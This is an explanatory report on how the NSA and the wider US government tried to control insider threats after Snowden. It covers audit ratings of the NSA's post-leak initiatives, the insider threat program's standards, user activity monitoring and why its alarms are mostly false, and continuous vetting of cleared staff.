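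The auditors rated two initiatives as effectively implemented, two as partly implemented and three as not effectively implemented.

| Initiative | When the NSA reported it complete | Auditors' rating | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a new system administration model | December 2014 | Effective | The model had tiers of access and a written policy |
| Assess the number of system administrators | August 2013 | Effective | The NSA sorted administrators into tiers and removed access that some did not need |
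| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Still under way in 2016 | Partial | Server racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Still under way in 2016 | Partial | The control did not cover all high-risk users |
| Oversee privileged users' activities | Not public | Not effective | Monitoring technology did not cover all privileged users |
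| Reduce the number of privileged users | July 2013 | Not effective | The NSA had no reliable starting count, and numbers later rose |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | March 2014 | Not effective | The NSA had no reliable starting count, and numbers later rose |

None of the seven initiatives was a 90 percent cut in administrators. One was to count administrators, and another was to reduce the wider group of privileged users by an amount the government has blacked out. The promised cut may have been part of that reduction, but the public text does not show whether it was.

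The initiatives that succeeded were also easier to finish. For the new administration model, the auditors checked that the document contained tiers and defined types of privileged user, and that a written policy described each level of access. The model is sensible. It follows the three tiers set by the Director of National Intelligence's office and arranges access as a pyramid, in which administrators get only the level their assigned tasks require. But it limits access only if the agency assigns people to the right tier and keeps checking that they still belong there. The less successful initiatives depended on that kind of continuing work.

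### Locks, logins and monitoring

The new rules for entering the data centers and machine rooms were working, and the auditors found that the NSA followed a consistent process for deciding who could enter. But when they tried to open server racks inside, they found racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. The NSA had no guidance on managing the keys and was not overseeing people and equipment closely enough inside the rooms.

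These gaps undid part of the process Lonny Anderson described in 2014, in which a third person issued the rack key. With the rack unlocked, a thief would have to get past only the colleague in the room.

The NSA had begun to introduce two-stage authentication for its highest-risk administrators, which makes a captured password, like the one Snowden used, much less useful. But it had not extended the control to all system and network administrators, or even to all those it considered high risk. Officials told the auditors that they had no formal process for deciding which Tier 2 administrators to include in the first round.

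The auditors also tested whether two-stage authentication kept people out of systems they were not approved to use, but the published version omits the results. It also omits nearly all of the findings on monitoring, except the conclusion that the NSA had not fully put in place the technology to oversee privileged users. Three years after the leak, some of the people with the most access were therefore working without the automated oversight the NSA had planned.

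### How the NSA lost count

The NSA needed to know how many privileged users it had before it could reduce the number, but it did not know. In June 2013 it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a figure from a manually kept spreadsheet. When the auditors asked to see the spreadsheet, officials said they no longer had it. They also could not document how many users had lost access or how many there had been before and after the reduction.

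The auditors pieced together what happened from interviews and emails:

1. Soon after the leak, the NSA took privileged access away from a group of users. Its deputy chief information officer called the choice of users arbitrary.
2. Between July and September 2013, those who wanted their access back had to email a request with a justification.
3. The NSA later made some privileged users enroll again from zero, but did not require this of the rest.
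4. Once enrollment began, the number of privileged users rose continually. The auditors' timeline runs to May 2016.

The NSA had recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013, when users were still asking to have their access restored. A month later, Alexander told the conference that his cut in administrators was not happening fast enough.

The NSA also lacked a reliable count of its data transfer agents. It kept that list by hand too, and the list had become corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials then estimated the number of agents but acknowledged that they could not support the estimate. In January 2014 the NSA made everyone who wanted data transfer authority apply for it. By March it had an actual count, which was lower than the estimate, and it declared the initiative complete. The number of approved agents grew steadily over the next 12 months.

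The government has withheld the real figures, but invented ones show how this method can turn growth into a reported reduction. Suppose an agency guesses that it has 5,000 transfer agents when it really has 2,500. It makes everyone reapply and approves 3,000. The agency can report a 40 percent cut from its guess, even though it has 20 percent more agents than it started with. If the number rises to 3,600 a year later, the agency can still report a 28 percent cut from its guess, although it now has 44 percent more agents than it started with and 20 percent more than in its first reliable count.

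The guess could also have been right, in which case the same 3,000 approvals would reflect a real reduction. Nobody can tell without a reliable starting count. The auditors objected that the NSA presented the new count as the result of a reduction when it should have treated it as the starting point for one.

Making people reapply was still worthwhile, because it gave the NSA a list it could check, and nobody would write a justification for a forgotten account. The deputy chief information officer said the aim for transfer agents had been to overhaul the process and vet everyone in it, not to lower the number. That aim is reasonable, but the initiative the NSA reported to Congress as part of its program was to reduce the number.

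When the audit became public, some readers suspected more than poor record-keeping. In *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, Schneier quoted Marcy Wheeler, who saw two possible explanations for the missing lists. One was that the agency had something to hide, so someone there had made the lists unavailable or they had never existed. The other was that an adversary had damaged them to hide who else could carry files out. Schneier wrote that he had assumed the NSA did more after Snowden.

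Disorder seems a likelier cause than sabotage, for which the public part of the audit gives no evidence. One of Schneier's readers asked why the NSA needed a spreadsheet when any privileged user could get the list from the computers themselves. That works on a single, centrally managed network, but until August 2016 the NSA's chief information officer directly managed only the office networks and some large systems, while other directorates ran their own. A full list would have required each directorate to report who had access to every system it ran.

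The number of privileged users may also have grown because of the NSA's normal work. The NSA told the auditors that its work changed daily with world events, and that it was doing most of the technical work to adapt its systems to a new computing environment for all the intelligence agencies. Building that environment would have needed people with administrator rights, so it may have added privileged users in the years when the NSA expected their number to fall. The public record doesn't show how much of the growth came from this.

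Whatever caused the growth, it makes the 90 percent cut hard to believe. If about 900 people had lost administrator rights in those years, the wider group should have shrunk unless others replaced them. The NSA may have cut the number of administrators while giving similar access to people in other jobs. That would have technically kept its promise but done little to reduce the risk.

### Action before planning

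The auditors concluded that the three least successful initiatives fell short because the NSA had no overall strategy for them. The NSA decided what would count as carrying out an initiative in working groups and informal meetings, and nobody recorded the discussions. It did not set out in advance how it would measure completion. In some cases it wrote the internal report on an initiative after declaring the work done.

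The deputy chief information officer repeatedly told the auditors that the NSA had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks and planning how to reduce them. The agency assessed the risks to its systems in April 2016, almost three years after the program began and ten months after the deadline.

The NSA's chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, agreed with all the auditors' recommendations but disputed the report's tone. He asked them to replace the sentence about action and risk with wording such as "tactical", "sense of urgency" or "reactionary". They accepted that those words described how the NSA had acted but kept the original sentence. He also argued that finishing everything by June 2015 had not been feasible, and that no agency could eliminate the insider threat. He said the NSA had made extensive progress in a short time and called the result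 "a good news story".

In the summer of 2013 the NSA did not know whether another administrator was copying files, so it made sense to remove access quickly and leave questions for later. The auditors agreed that the agency had reduced some of the risk. Urgency is a weaker excuse for 2014 and 2015, when the NSA had time to record its starting counts and check whether the numbers were falling. It also doesn't explain why the agency told Congress that initiatives were complete when the auditors found some of them only partly done.

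The NSA agreed to the auditors' recommendations, but its written promises fell short of them. The auditors wanted two-stage authentication and automated monitoring for every system and network administrator. Smithberger's authentication plan left out some administrators, and he did not commit to monitoring all privileged users. The auditors also wanted the people who approve privileged access to follow a consistent process based on what each job needs, but he named no specific steps to ensure this. The auditors asked the NSA to respond again by September 27, 2016.

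### From counting administrators to observing them

In the summer of 2015, the NSA started a second program, Secure the Enterprise, to extend its protections to all its networks. Congress required another audit, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017). The government blacked out nearly all the findings but left most of the recommendations and part of the NSA's reply readable.

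The recommendations suggest that basic inventories were still missing. The auditors wanted the NSA to:

- identify every device on its networks automatically and check that it met security policy
- confirm the number and location of its enclaves, which are networks that it keeps separate from the rest
- find every desktop computer on its network and work out how to monitor those where it was not yet recording user activity
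- check whether the initiatives that it had reported as complete really met their goals

The auditors made ten recommendations and classed eight as unresolved, meaning the NSA had either not agreed to act or not proposed steps that would solve the problem. The agency wrote that it agreed with the findings, so it had probably not proposed adequate steps.

In a November 2017 letter, the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, acknowledged that the agency had lacked a prioritized strategy and had been unable to carry out its plans fully. He wrote that its internal controls were insufficient and that it had not set up adequate physical inspections. The NSA said that, to catch up, it had put one official in charge of all its networks and written checklists for every enclave. Twelve teams were helping enclave owners meet the requirements, and a dashboard tracked progress. The agency expected to finish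 between April and June 2018 and invited the auditors to return after that.

The NSA also wrote that Secure the Net had begun with a formal risk assessment, but its own deputy chief information officer had said in the previous audit that it had not. The earlier account is more credible because the NSA had asked the auditors at the time to call its approach reactionary.

In the 2017 documents, the NSA had a different goal, which was to ensure that "no system administrator can take actions without being observed" and that none could cover his or her tracks. The readable text gives no target for the number of administrators. The new goal is more useful than a head count because a single unobserved administrator may do more damage than a hundred observed ones. It is also harder to meet, because the NSA must know about every administrator and every machine.

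The NSA and its auditors still disagreed about measurement, including how to count bag checks. The auditors reported that the NSA had carried out fewer random entrance inspections after introducing them as a security initiative. The NSA replied that the auditors had left out another kind of inspection, which guards carried out at exits, and that exit inspections had increased overall. But the guards did these extra checks without metal detectors, so they might find a stack of papers in a bag but could easily miss a small USB drive in a pocket.

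### What the NSA's own inspectors found

The NSA's own inspector general began publishing unclassified reports in July 2018, just after the NSA had expected to finish its security work. In the first report, inspectors said they had found "many instances of non-compliance" with rules for protecting networks and data. According to a Daily Beast story reposted on the Interesting People mailing list, the NSA had not carried out its plans for multi-person access to data centers and equipment rooms, and was not scanning removable media for viruses.

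The Hill noted in *NSA watchdog finds 'many issues of non-compliance' in agency's data handling* that none of the problems was serious enough to need immediate reporting to the NSA's director or Congress. The NSA (2018) said it agreed with all the recommendations. The trade publication MeriTalk picked out a more basic problem in the same report, the lack of an authoritative inventory of the agency's systems. Without one, the NSA could not be sure that it had found every machine with an administrator account.

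The NSA was also slow to control its purchases of information technology. In 2011 the inspector general found that NSA offices and contractors could buy it without the required approvals. Ten years later the agency had an automated check for software purchases but was still developing one for hardware.

In July 2019 the inspector general again found data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person access, as Defense One (2019) reported. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021), which covers April to September 2021, repeated the finding eight years after Alexander said that only teams of two could enter the server rooms.

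The 2021 report lists the finding among significant recommendations that were still outstanding, in wording close to that of 2018. The repetition could therefore reflect the same unfinished work rather than new failures found each year. The public reports also don't give the number of rooms that failed or show whether the share was falling. They do show that the NSA had not solved the problem everywhere, and that inspectors considered it important enough to keep telling Congress.

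In the same six months, the inspector general completed an audit of the NSA's security and counterintelligence staff. Congress had ordered the audit because of the insider threat. The inspector general found weaknesses that increased the risk of people bringing in or removing classified material, but kept the details secret. One published finding was that the security office could not account for 46 percent of the forms that record items confiscated from staff and visitors.

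Another inquiry found that the NSA had no robust process for identifying everyone who worked in cybersecurity roles. That group is not the same as its privileged users, but the agency's difficulty in counting people by what they do clearly continued after the spreadsheet went missing.

The NSA's information security ratings also improved. Each year, evaluators rate the information security of federal agencies on a scale from 1 ("ad hoc") to 5 ("optimized"), and a program generally has to reach level 4 to count as effective. In the fiscal year 2021 evaluation, six of eight main areas at the NSA reached level 3, up from one the year before, but none reached level 4, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022).

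Only identity and access management, which covers how an agency decides who can log in and what they can do, had already reached level 3. This is the area closest to the controls on administrators, so the NSA may have handled accounts better than its overall record suggests. However, an agency can reach level 3 by applying its policies consistently, without measuring how well they work.

The most recent result is less favorable. An independent accounting firm tested the NSA's security program from October 2024 through May 2025, reported 13 findings in five of the six areas it examined, and concluded that the program as a whole was not effective, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). The firm attributed this to managers not consistently carrying out and enforcing security policies. The Defense Department's auditors had written something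 similar about Secure the Net nine years earlier.

The rating covers the agency's whole information security program, including how it governs risk and recovers from incidents, so it does not specifically measure the controls on administrators. The NSA could fail even if it watched its administrators closely, or pass with a few server racks left unlocked. The public summary does not identify the 13 findings, so readers cannot tell whether any of them concerned privileged access.

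During the same period, inspectors also carried out a joint inspection of NSA Hawaii, where Snowden had worked. The public report gives the inspection's general purpose but none of its findings.

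## What does the government-wide insider threat program require, and what can its monitoring detect?

The NSA also has to follow the rules of a government-wide insider threat program, which covers every executive branch agency that uses classified networks. President Barack Obama ordered the program in October 2011, twenty months before the first Snowden story, although many of its rules appeared in 2013 and 2014.

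### A program older than the Snowden leaks

Obama issued the White House's *Executive Order 13587* (2011) on October 7 in response to Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who gave a huge collection of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. According to a White House fact sheet, a committee formed after those leaks proposed a new structure for sharing and protecting classified information, which led to the order. Reporters connected the order to the leaks at the time, as in Route Fifty's *Obama issues 'WikiLeaks Order' to protect classified nets* (2011).

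The order created the National Insider Threat Task Force and gave it a year to write binding minimum standards. Obama issued them about six weeks late, on November 21, 2012, in the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012). Agencies then had until May 2013 to set up their insider threat programs, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Insider Threats* (2015). Snowden flew to Hong Kong that same month, so he copied the NSA files while agencies were still setting up their programs.

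Snowden's leaks seem to have sped up the work. In July 2013 US Cyber Command, which defends military networks, ordered the whole Defense Department to adopt short-term safeguards against insiders. The same month, the White House sent agencies a memorandum on complying with the 2012 policy, which the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) still lists among the program's basic documents. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018) lists two more documents from February 2014, a memorandum on near-term measures against damaging leaks and a directive on protecting national security computer systems from insiders. A 2016 version of the directive added an annex on privileged users, according to the task force's *NITTF Technical* page, but the government has not publicly released that version.

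Obama's order made the NSA's director and the Secretary of Defense jointly responsible for protecting classified networks across the government. They were to develop technical standards and assess whether other agencies complied. This role was awkward for the NSA, which had itself lost documents to Snowden. By January 2015, the NSA had assessed only one component of the Defense Department.

### What each agency must set up

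The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly lead the task force, which draws staff from the FBI and from the government's counterintelligence office. It trains agencies, advises them and checks their programs against 26 minimum standards. These fall into six groups, which require each agency to have:

- a senior official who runs the program, writes its policy and reports to the agency's head every year
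- program staff with training in counterintelligence, privacy law and the handling of personal records
- access for those staff to records from across the agency
- monitoring of what users do on classified networks
- training that teaches employees to recognize and report a possible insider threat
- a central team, usually called a hub, that combines the information and manages the response

The hub can draw on a wide range of records. The task force's guide lists polygraph reports, building entry logs, foreign travel, performance reviews, disciplinary files, garnished wages and mental health records. The senior official may have to request especially sensitive records case by case. When something looks wrong, the hub's analysts first look for an innocent explanation. If they can't find one, they open an inquiry, and suspected spying cases go to the FBI.

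A hub combines records because each one alone may mean little. A hub in Hawaii might have learned that Snowden had crashed a group of servers, that his network drive was overfull, and that he was visiting his old office at night after changing jobs. Each had an ordinary explanation, but together they might have prompted someone to look at what he was copying. For that to happen, someone would have had to report each one to the hub.

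### Who grades the agencies, and on what

Agencies assess themselves every year, and the order also provides for independent assessments by the NSA and the task force. The Defense Department grades itself every quarter on 63 indicators, which cover topics such as removable media and whether the department has issued a plan for its insider threat program.

The National Insider Threat Task Force had assessed more than 85 departments and agencies by the time it published its *Insider Threat Guide* (2017), and more than 97 by 2024. Its assessors compare an agency's policies and practices with the minimum standards, which are fairly easy to meet. An agency can satisfy the standard for combining information by having members of a working group bring paper files to a meeting. It could probably meet all 26 standards without ever testing whether its monitoring would catch a thief. The task force calls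 the minimum standards "just the first step", and it later published a framework for more mature programs, as Intelligence Community News reported.

Many agencies were slow to meet the program's standards. GAO examined six Defense Department components and found that only two had met all the standards by January 2015, twenty months after the deadline. All six said that they could monitor users on classified networks, but the extent of their monitoring varied. Two monitored users widely, and one monitored only a small pilot group. Two others relied on an application that, according to the task force, did not provide full monitoring. Only three of the six had a baseline of normal activity. GAO did not choose the six as a representative sample, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the department.

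Department-level oversight was also weak. Congress had required the department to keep analyzing the gaps in its defenses against insiders. In March 2013 the department reported that a survey was under way, but it later suspended it for lack of money and staff and did not tell Congress. Officials in the office responsible for the whole program told GAO they did not review the NSA's assessments.

The Defense Department did better with narrow technical orders. Cyber Command inspected 89 units between October 2013 and June 2014 and reported that nearly all were complying with its July 2013 safeguards. GAO did not verify that result, but it fits the pattern at the NSA, where tasks with a clear end were easier to complete than those that needed continuing work. In November 2017, the department's inspector general still found that the department had made progress but needed to make more, according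 to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon watchdog DoD remains vulnerable to insider threats* (2017).

The Department of Energy, which looks after the nation's nuclear weapons, did worse. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) reported that the department set up its program in 2014 but still had not put all the required measures in place more than eight years later. Seven of the 26 were missing, according to The Hill's *Watchdog*. The department had split responsibility between two offices that did not work together closely enough, and had not worked out what resources the program needed. It also did not ensure that employees learned to identify and report possible threats.

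The Department of Energy fell short despite repeated warnings. Independent reviewers had given it nearly 50 findings and recommendations over the years, Defense One (2023) reported, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had raised four of the unmet standards in a March 2022 memo. The task force can assess agencies and report what it finds, but Energy's record suggests that it has little power to make them act.

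### The program in 2025 and 2026

The task force belongs to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In 2025 the Trump administration began to shrink ODNI, and an agency fact sheet put the planned reduction at nearly 50 percent. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) cites a former senior official who said the center's leadership had gone from six senior and assistant directors to one acting director, and reports that others expected further cuts. Officials said that only Congress could close the center. A section of a Senate intelligence bill for fiscal year 2026, reproduced by BillSponsor, would transfer the center to the FBI.

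The National Counterintelligence and Security Center was still operating under the Director of National Intelligence in September 2026, according to its website. It had a permanent director, George Street, and listed stronger "insider risk programs" among its aims. The site did not name the task force, whose own page, ODNI's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*, had moved to an archive that the government no longer updates. The public record does not show how many people still assess agencies. If few do, agencies will depend more on grading themselves.

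### What the monitoring records

User activity monitoring is software that records and analyzes what identified people do on a network. The detailed rules come from the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security requirements for computers that hold national security information. Its Directive 504, the February 2014 directive on insiders, requires agencies to be able to record a person's actions at any time, on any device that reaches government information. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017) sets out five necessary capabilities:

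- keystroke monitoring, which records what a person types
- full application content, such as the text of emails and chats, and any data that the person imports or exports
- screen capture, which saves images of what the person sees
- file shadowing, which follows a document even after someone renames or moves it
- attribution, which ties all this data to a specific user

In a typical setup, a small program called an agent runs on each computer and collects the data, following instructions from a central server. Analysts write triggers, which are rules that produce an alert when the data matches them. A simple trigger might produce an alert whenever someone who is not a data transfer agent writes a file to a USB drive. The analyst who receives the alert can look at the screen images from the minutes before and after. Some agencies can also watch a user's screen almost live.

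User activity monitoring records much more than the audit logs that most large organizations keep. A log might show that an account opened a file at 9:14 and copied it at 9:15. Monitoring can also show what the file contained, what the person typed next, and where the copy went, even if it was renamed. This ability to track copies, called file shadowing, would have been particularly useful against Snowden, whose job included moving documents between servers. It could have shown that he also copied some of them to his own drive.

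Attributing activity to a person is difficult because the software records which account was used, and the user's identity has to be inferred. Snowden used a colleague's digital certificate and password, so a record of that activity could have carried the colleague's name. The hub can check such a record against building entry logs, or notice that the colleague's certificate was in use at Snowden's desk. Without such checks, even good monitoring could produce detailed evidence against the wrong employee.

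Agencies also have difficulty monitoring every system and user. Many use classified networks they do not own. The network's owner must then do the monitoring and share the results under a written agreement, although it knows less about the users and their work. The task force also acknowledges that agencies have trouble installing the monitoring software on some of the most secret systems. The NSA's auditors found that by 2016 the agency had not extended its monitoring to all privileged users.

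Agencies must collect the data and be able to set triggers, but more advanced analysis is optional. In Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat* (2025), Michael Crosland, an executive at the monitoring company DTEX Systems, criticized this and argued that the directive should require anomaly detection and behavioral baselining, in which software models each person's usual behavior and looks for departures from it. His company stands to gain from such a rule, but the gap he describes is real. Ten years earlier, GAO found that three of the six components it reviewed lacked a baseline.

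Crosland's main example also shows how little computer monitoring may detect. In May 2025 the government arrested Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, who had allegedly copied Top Secret material onto paper by hand. There were no large file transfers, and the writing itself was not done on a computer. Crosland argued that software might have detected a change in which files Laatsch opened, which is plausible but untested.

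### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agency has 1,000 system administrators, one of whom is a thief, and its monitoring software has only a 1 percent chance each day of raising an alarm about any given honest administrator. Over a year of 250 working days, the 999 honest administrators would set off about 2,500 false alarms (999 × 250 × 0.01), or about ten every working day.

Suppose the thief copies files on 20 days of the year and the software has a 50 percent chance of detecting it each time. The software will raise about ten alarms about the thief, so an alarm picked at random has about a 1 in 250 chance of pointing to a real theft. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. When a test is for something very rare, most positive results are wrong, even if the test is rarely wrong about any one person.

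At half an hour per alarm, 2,500 alarms take 1,250 hours, less than a year's work for one analyst. A greater danger than the workload is that the analyst gets used to false alarms, as the guards at Y-12 apparently did. An honest administrator has a 92 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm during the year, so being flagged is almost no evidence of wrongdoing.

Repeated alarms can be stronger evidence than a single alarm, depending on how false alarms are distributed. If false alarms fall on people at random, the average honest administrator will have two or three a year, and only about 1 in 4,000 will have ten or more, so the thief, with ten, would stand out. But false alarms are not random, because they depend on people's jobs. If they all came from the 100 administrators who move files in bulk, as Snowden did in his job, each of those people would have about 25 a year, more than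 the thief.

The agency could make its triggers stricter, which would produce fewer false alarms but miss more thefts. Or it could keep the triggers and check each alarm against the administrator's assigned work. The table compares these approaches. All of its figures are invented, including the assumption that assigned work explains 95 percent of the false alarms.

| Approach | False alarms in a year | Alarms about the thief | Share of alarms that are real |
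|---|---|---|---|
| Original triggers (1 percent false alarms a day, 50 percent detection) | About 2,500 | 10 | 0.4 percent |
| Stricter triggers (0.1 percent false alarms a day, 10 percent detection) | About 250 | 2 | 0.8 percent |
| Original triggers, compared with assigned work | About 125 | 10 | 7 percent |

Even with stricter triggers, a thief who steals on 20 separate days still has an 88 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm, but more than 99 percent of alarms remain false. Comparing alarms with assigned work helps far more because it uses new information. About one alarm in 14 is then real, so an analyst who knows this has good reason to take each one seriously.

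### Why administrators are the hardest to monitor

The government's list of events that agencies should record includes changes to security settings, use of the highest level of access, system restarts and after-hours use of privileges. Any of these would be strange for an office worker, but administrators do them routinely. A trigger that works well on analysts or accountants may therefore be useless on administrators, who can do the most damage.

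Administrators also maintain the monitoring software. The task force warns agencies not to share details of their monitoring plans, especially the more complex triggers, with the chief information officer's staff, who install the software and include the highest concentration of privileged users. An administrator who knows that the software reacts when someone copies 1,000 files can copy 900 without triggering it. Snowden had already used this kind of knowledge when he chose a workstation based on what the network recorded.

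The task force recommends extra monitoring for privileged users, and some agencies store the resulting data on a separate network that ordinary administrators do not control. Monitoring also gives a new group unusual access, because the analysts can read their colleagues' emails and see their screens. Several agencies therefore have supervisors, peers or outsiders review what the analysts do. Laatsch's arrest suggests this precaution is sensible.

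It is most useful to compare an administrator's activity with their assigned work. The task force makes a similar point about personnel records, which can explain apparently strange conduct by showing a person's job, supervisor and current duties. Work orders would allow a more precise comparison. If an administrator has an order to move a folder from one server to another, the software can check whether the files went only there. A search of a colleague's network drive should match a request from that colleague. Snowden's searches for papers about his own job application would have failed this test, and so would his evening visits to a workstation that his new job did not require.

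The comparison between administrators' actions and their work orders must be detailed to be useful. A work order that says only "transfer files" would have covered much of Snowden's copying. Administrators also must not write their own work orders, or a thief could justify the theft in advance. Some legitimate work will never have an order, because an administrator who finds a failing server at night fixes it first and does the paperwork later. An agency that required every action to match an order would either slow repairs or teach its analysts to ignore mismatches.

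An agency can also reduce false alarms by making the suspicious action rare. If only a few data transfer agents may use removable media, an attempt by anyone else is a strong signal, even if the software has little data on that person's habits. By early 2015 the Defense Department reported that it had a tool to alert officials when someone tried to write to a disc or USB drive. Such alerts work better when the agency has already restricted what people can do, so monitoring partly complements the simpler controls and is a poor replacement for them.

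### Binney and Anderson on watching every keystroke

In their 2014 NPR interviews, William Binney and Lonny Anderson disagreed about whether keystroke monitoring would have stopped Snowden. Binney, who thought it would, said he had developed such a program at the NSA and proposed it in 1992 or 1993. He said the agency turned it down because staff found it too intrusive and did not want "that kind of big brother watching us". If the NSA had accepted it, he said, the program would have identified Snowden as soon as he started downloading.

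Anderson disagreed, apparently because Snowden had permission to move the documents he copied. "He didn't breach. He didn't hack," Anderson said.

Anderson is right about keystroke monitoring on its own. A person can collect thousands of pages with a scraping tool by typing one short command, which may look the same whether or not the copying is authorized. A complete record of Snowden's typing would have contained the evidence, but someone would have needed a reason to look for it among the typing of a thousand other administrators. Binney's claim that the program would have found him "right away" assumes that the software could distinguish authorized from unauthorized copying, and nobody has tested this on Snowden's case.

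But Anderson's argument doesn't rule out other kinds of monitoring. Someone allowed to move a document isn't necessarily allowed to keep a copy, and software that tracks files can detect the extra copy. Monitoring could also have caught Snowden doing things he had no permission to do, such as searching colleagues' drives for his own purposes. Even a late discovery would have been valuable, because he kept copying for ten months.

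Directive 504 had already made keystroke monitoring compulsory on classified systems that February, before they spoke to NPR, so the NSA had to adopt something like Binney's idea as well as the two-person rule he ridiculed. A two-person rule can stop a particular action before it happens, while monitoring can reveal a pattern across many actions that each looked harmless.

Anderson also told Welna that he was certain nobody at the NSA was trying to do what Snowden had done. On June 17, 2013, when the White House asked him whether there was another Snowden, he had said he didn't know. The earlier answer was better, because a lack of convincing alarms can mean either that there is no thief or that the software has missed one. The NSA's monitoring did not yet cover all its privileged users, so the agency had no good way to tell which was true.

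### Whistleblowers and the insider threat program

Critics have objected from early on that a program built to find disloyal employees may also identify and frighten honest ones who want to report wrongdoing. Obama's order attracted little notice in 2011. In the summer of 2013, numerous articles discussed it amid a wider argument about government action against whistleblowers, according to *Federal Employees and the Insider Threat to National Security* (2013), an article on FedSmith, a site for federal employees.

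The program's materials partly support the worry. The records a hub may find useful include equal opportunity complaints, which employees file when they believe they have suffered discrimination. Crosland's list of warning signs in the Laatsch case includes "ideological dissatisfaction" and changes in sentiment. A person who has discovered an illegal program may well be dissatisfied and stay late opening unfamiliar files to confirm the discovery, which could look very much like the early stages of a leak.

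The government replies that the program does not interfere with lawful whistleblowing. Obama's order forbids agencies to use it to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The task force tells agencies to involve whistleblower protection officials when they design their programs and to teach staff the difference between whistleblowing and leaking. A disclosure is lawful whistleblowing if it goes to someone the law allows to receive it, such as an inspector general, and an unlawful leak if it goes to a newspaper.

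This limits what agencies may do, but the monitoring software can't apply that limit. Software that records every keystroke will also record an employee's complaint to the inspector general if the employee writes it on a monitored computer. Protection then depends on what the analysts do with the text, and the employee has to trust people who work for the agency that the complaint may embarrass.

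The rules also have weak points. If an inspector general refuses to give the hub a sensitive record, some agencies let a higher-level official make the final decision, and the task force's guide presents this as a good practice. The order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so an employee who suffers retaliation has to rely on the whistleblower laws.

None of this proves that hubs have targeted whistleblowers. The harm is hard to measure because it would mainly consist of complaints that people never make. It also matters for security, because an employee who believes the official channels are under surveillance has less reason to use them and more reason to go to a reporter, the outcome the program exists to prevent. Agencies could reduce the risk by giving staff a way to reach the inspector general that the hub does not monitor, and by having someone outside the agency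 check how analysts handle any complaint they come across.

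## How does continuous evaluation of cleared staff work, and what has it found?

Continuous evaluation is a system of automated, ongoing record checks on people who hold security clearances, covering such things as arrests, debts and foreign travel. It supplements user activity monitoring, which records what people do on an agency's computers, by looking for signs of trouble in the rest of their lives. It has replaced reviews done every several years, and the government now usually calls it continuous vetting.

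### Long gaps and a missed warning

Under the old rules, the government reinvestigated people with a Secret clearance every ten years and people with a Top Secret clearance every five. It typically collected nothing about them in between, according to *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security* (Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler, 2013), a history from a Defense Department research center. Someone with a Secret clearance could run up serious debts a year after one review and keep the clearance for nine more years before the next one.

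In Snowden's case, the poor quality of the review mattered more than the long gap between reviews. His reinvestigation was due in the fall of 2010. A private company working for the Office of Personnel Management finished it in May 2011, fourteen months before his first mass downloads, and reported nothing against him. The House Intelligence Committee cites a later government review that found several omissions. The investigators never tried to confirm that Snowden had worked for the CIA or to speak to his supervisors there, one of whom had recorded six counseling sessions about his behavior in roughly six months. They did not check his account of a past security violation. For character references, they relied on the two people he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

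The NSA had already missed a warning in 2009. US intelligence agencies share a database of clearance records called Scattered Castles. The NSA looked Snowden up there on March 31, 2009, found nothing unfavorable and approved his access a week later. About three weeks after the check, an entry appeared in his record, the contents of which the government has redacted. The database did not alert the NSA, a fault the government has since fixed.

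The committee thought it unclear whether the NSA would have treated Snowden differently if it had known about the entry. But when Dell tried to move him to a CIA contract in September 2010, the CIA refused him access because of the entry. Dell put him on leave for three months until it found him a job that needed no clearance. He returned to NSA work in early 2012, after an inconclusive polygraph test and a second one that he passed.

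### From a record to a decision

Continuous evaluation is meant to deliver such warnings automatically. In outline, it works as follows:

1. An agency enrolls a clearance holder, using identifying details from the questionnaire that applicants complete.
2. The system searches government and commercial databases for records about that person.
3. Programmed rules compare each record with a threshold, such as a certain amount of unpaid debt, and produce an alert if the record exceeds it.
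4. An analyst checks that the alert is valid and worth pursuing.
5. If it is, investigators gather the facts and an adjudicator, the official who decides on clearances, determines whether the person should keep the clearance.

The Defense Department's early version, the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES), drew on more than 40 databases. One holds the reports that banks and casinos must file on cash transactions above $10,000. According to Herbig and colleagues, these reports mattered because spies usually receive cash, and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, was the subject of three before his arrest in 1994.

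People must check the alerts because public records often lack a Social Security number or date of birth, so an arrest may belong to someone else with a similar name. Daniel Payne, who ran the Defense Department's security service, told Federal News Network (2017) that removing these false matches came first. Many of the remaining alerts do not lead to anyone losing a clearance. A supervisor may instead talk to the employee, issue a warning letter or restrict access to certain data.

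Two organizations run most of these checks. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) enrolls people from the Defense Department and many other agencies in a system called Mirador, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence offers its own system, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). In February 2026, DCSA also began enrolling more contractor staff in Rap Back, an FBI service that notifies an agency when police arrest someone whose fingerprints the service holds, so the agency does not have to keep searching for new arrests (DCSA 2026).

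### How the checks became compulsory

The idea of continuous evaluation is older than the Snowden leaks. In 1999, the Defense Department asked its researchers to plan a prototype of ACES. A 2008 executive order defined continuous evaluation as a review of a cleared person's background "at any time during the period of eligibility". The Federal Register (2014) reprinted that wording when the department announced its new records system.

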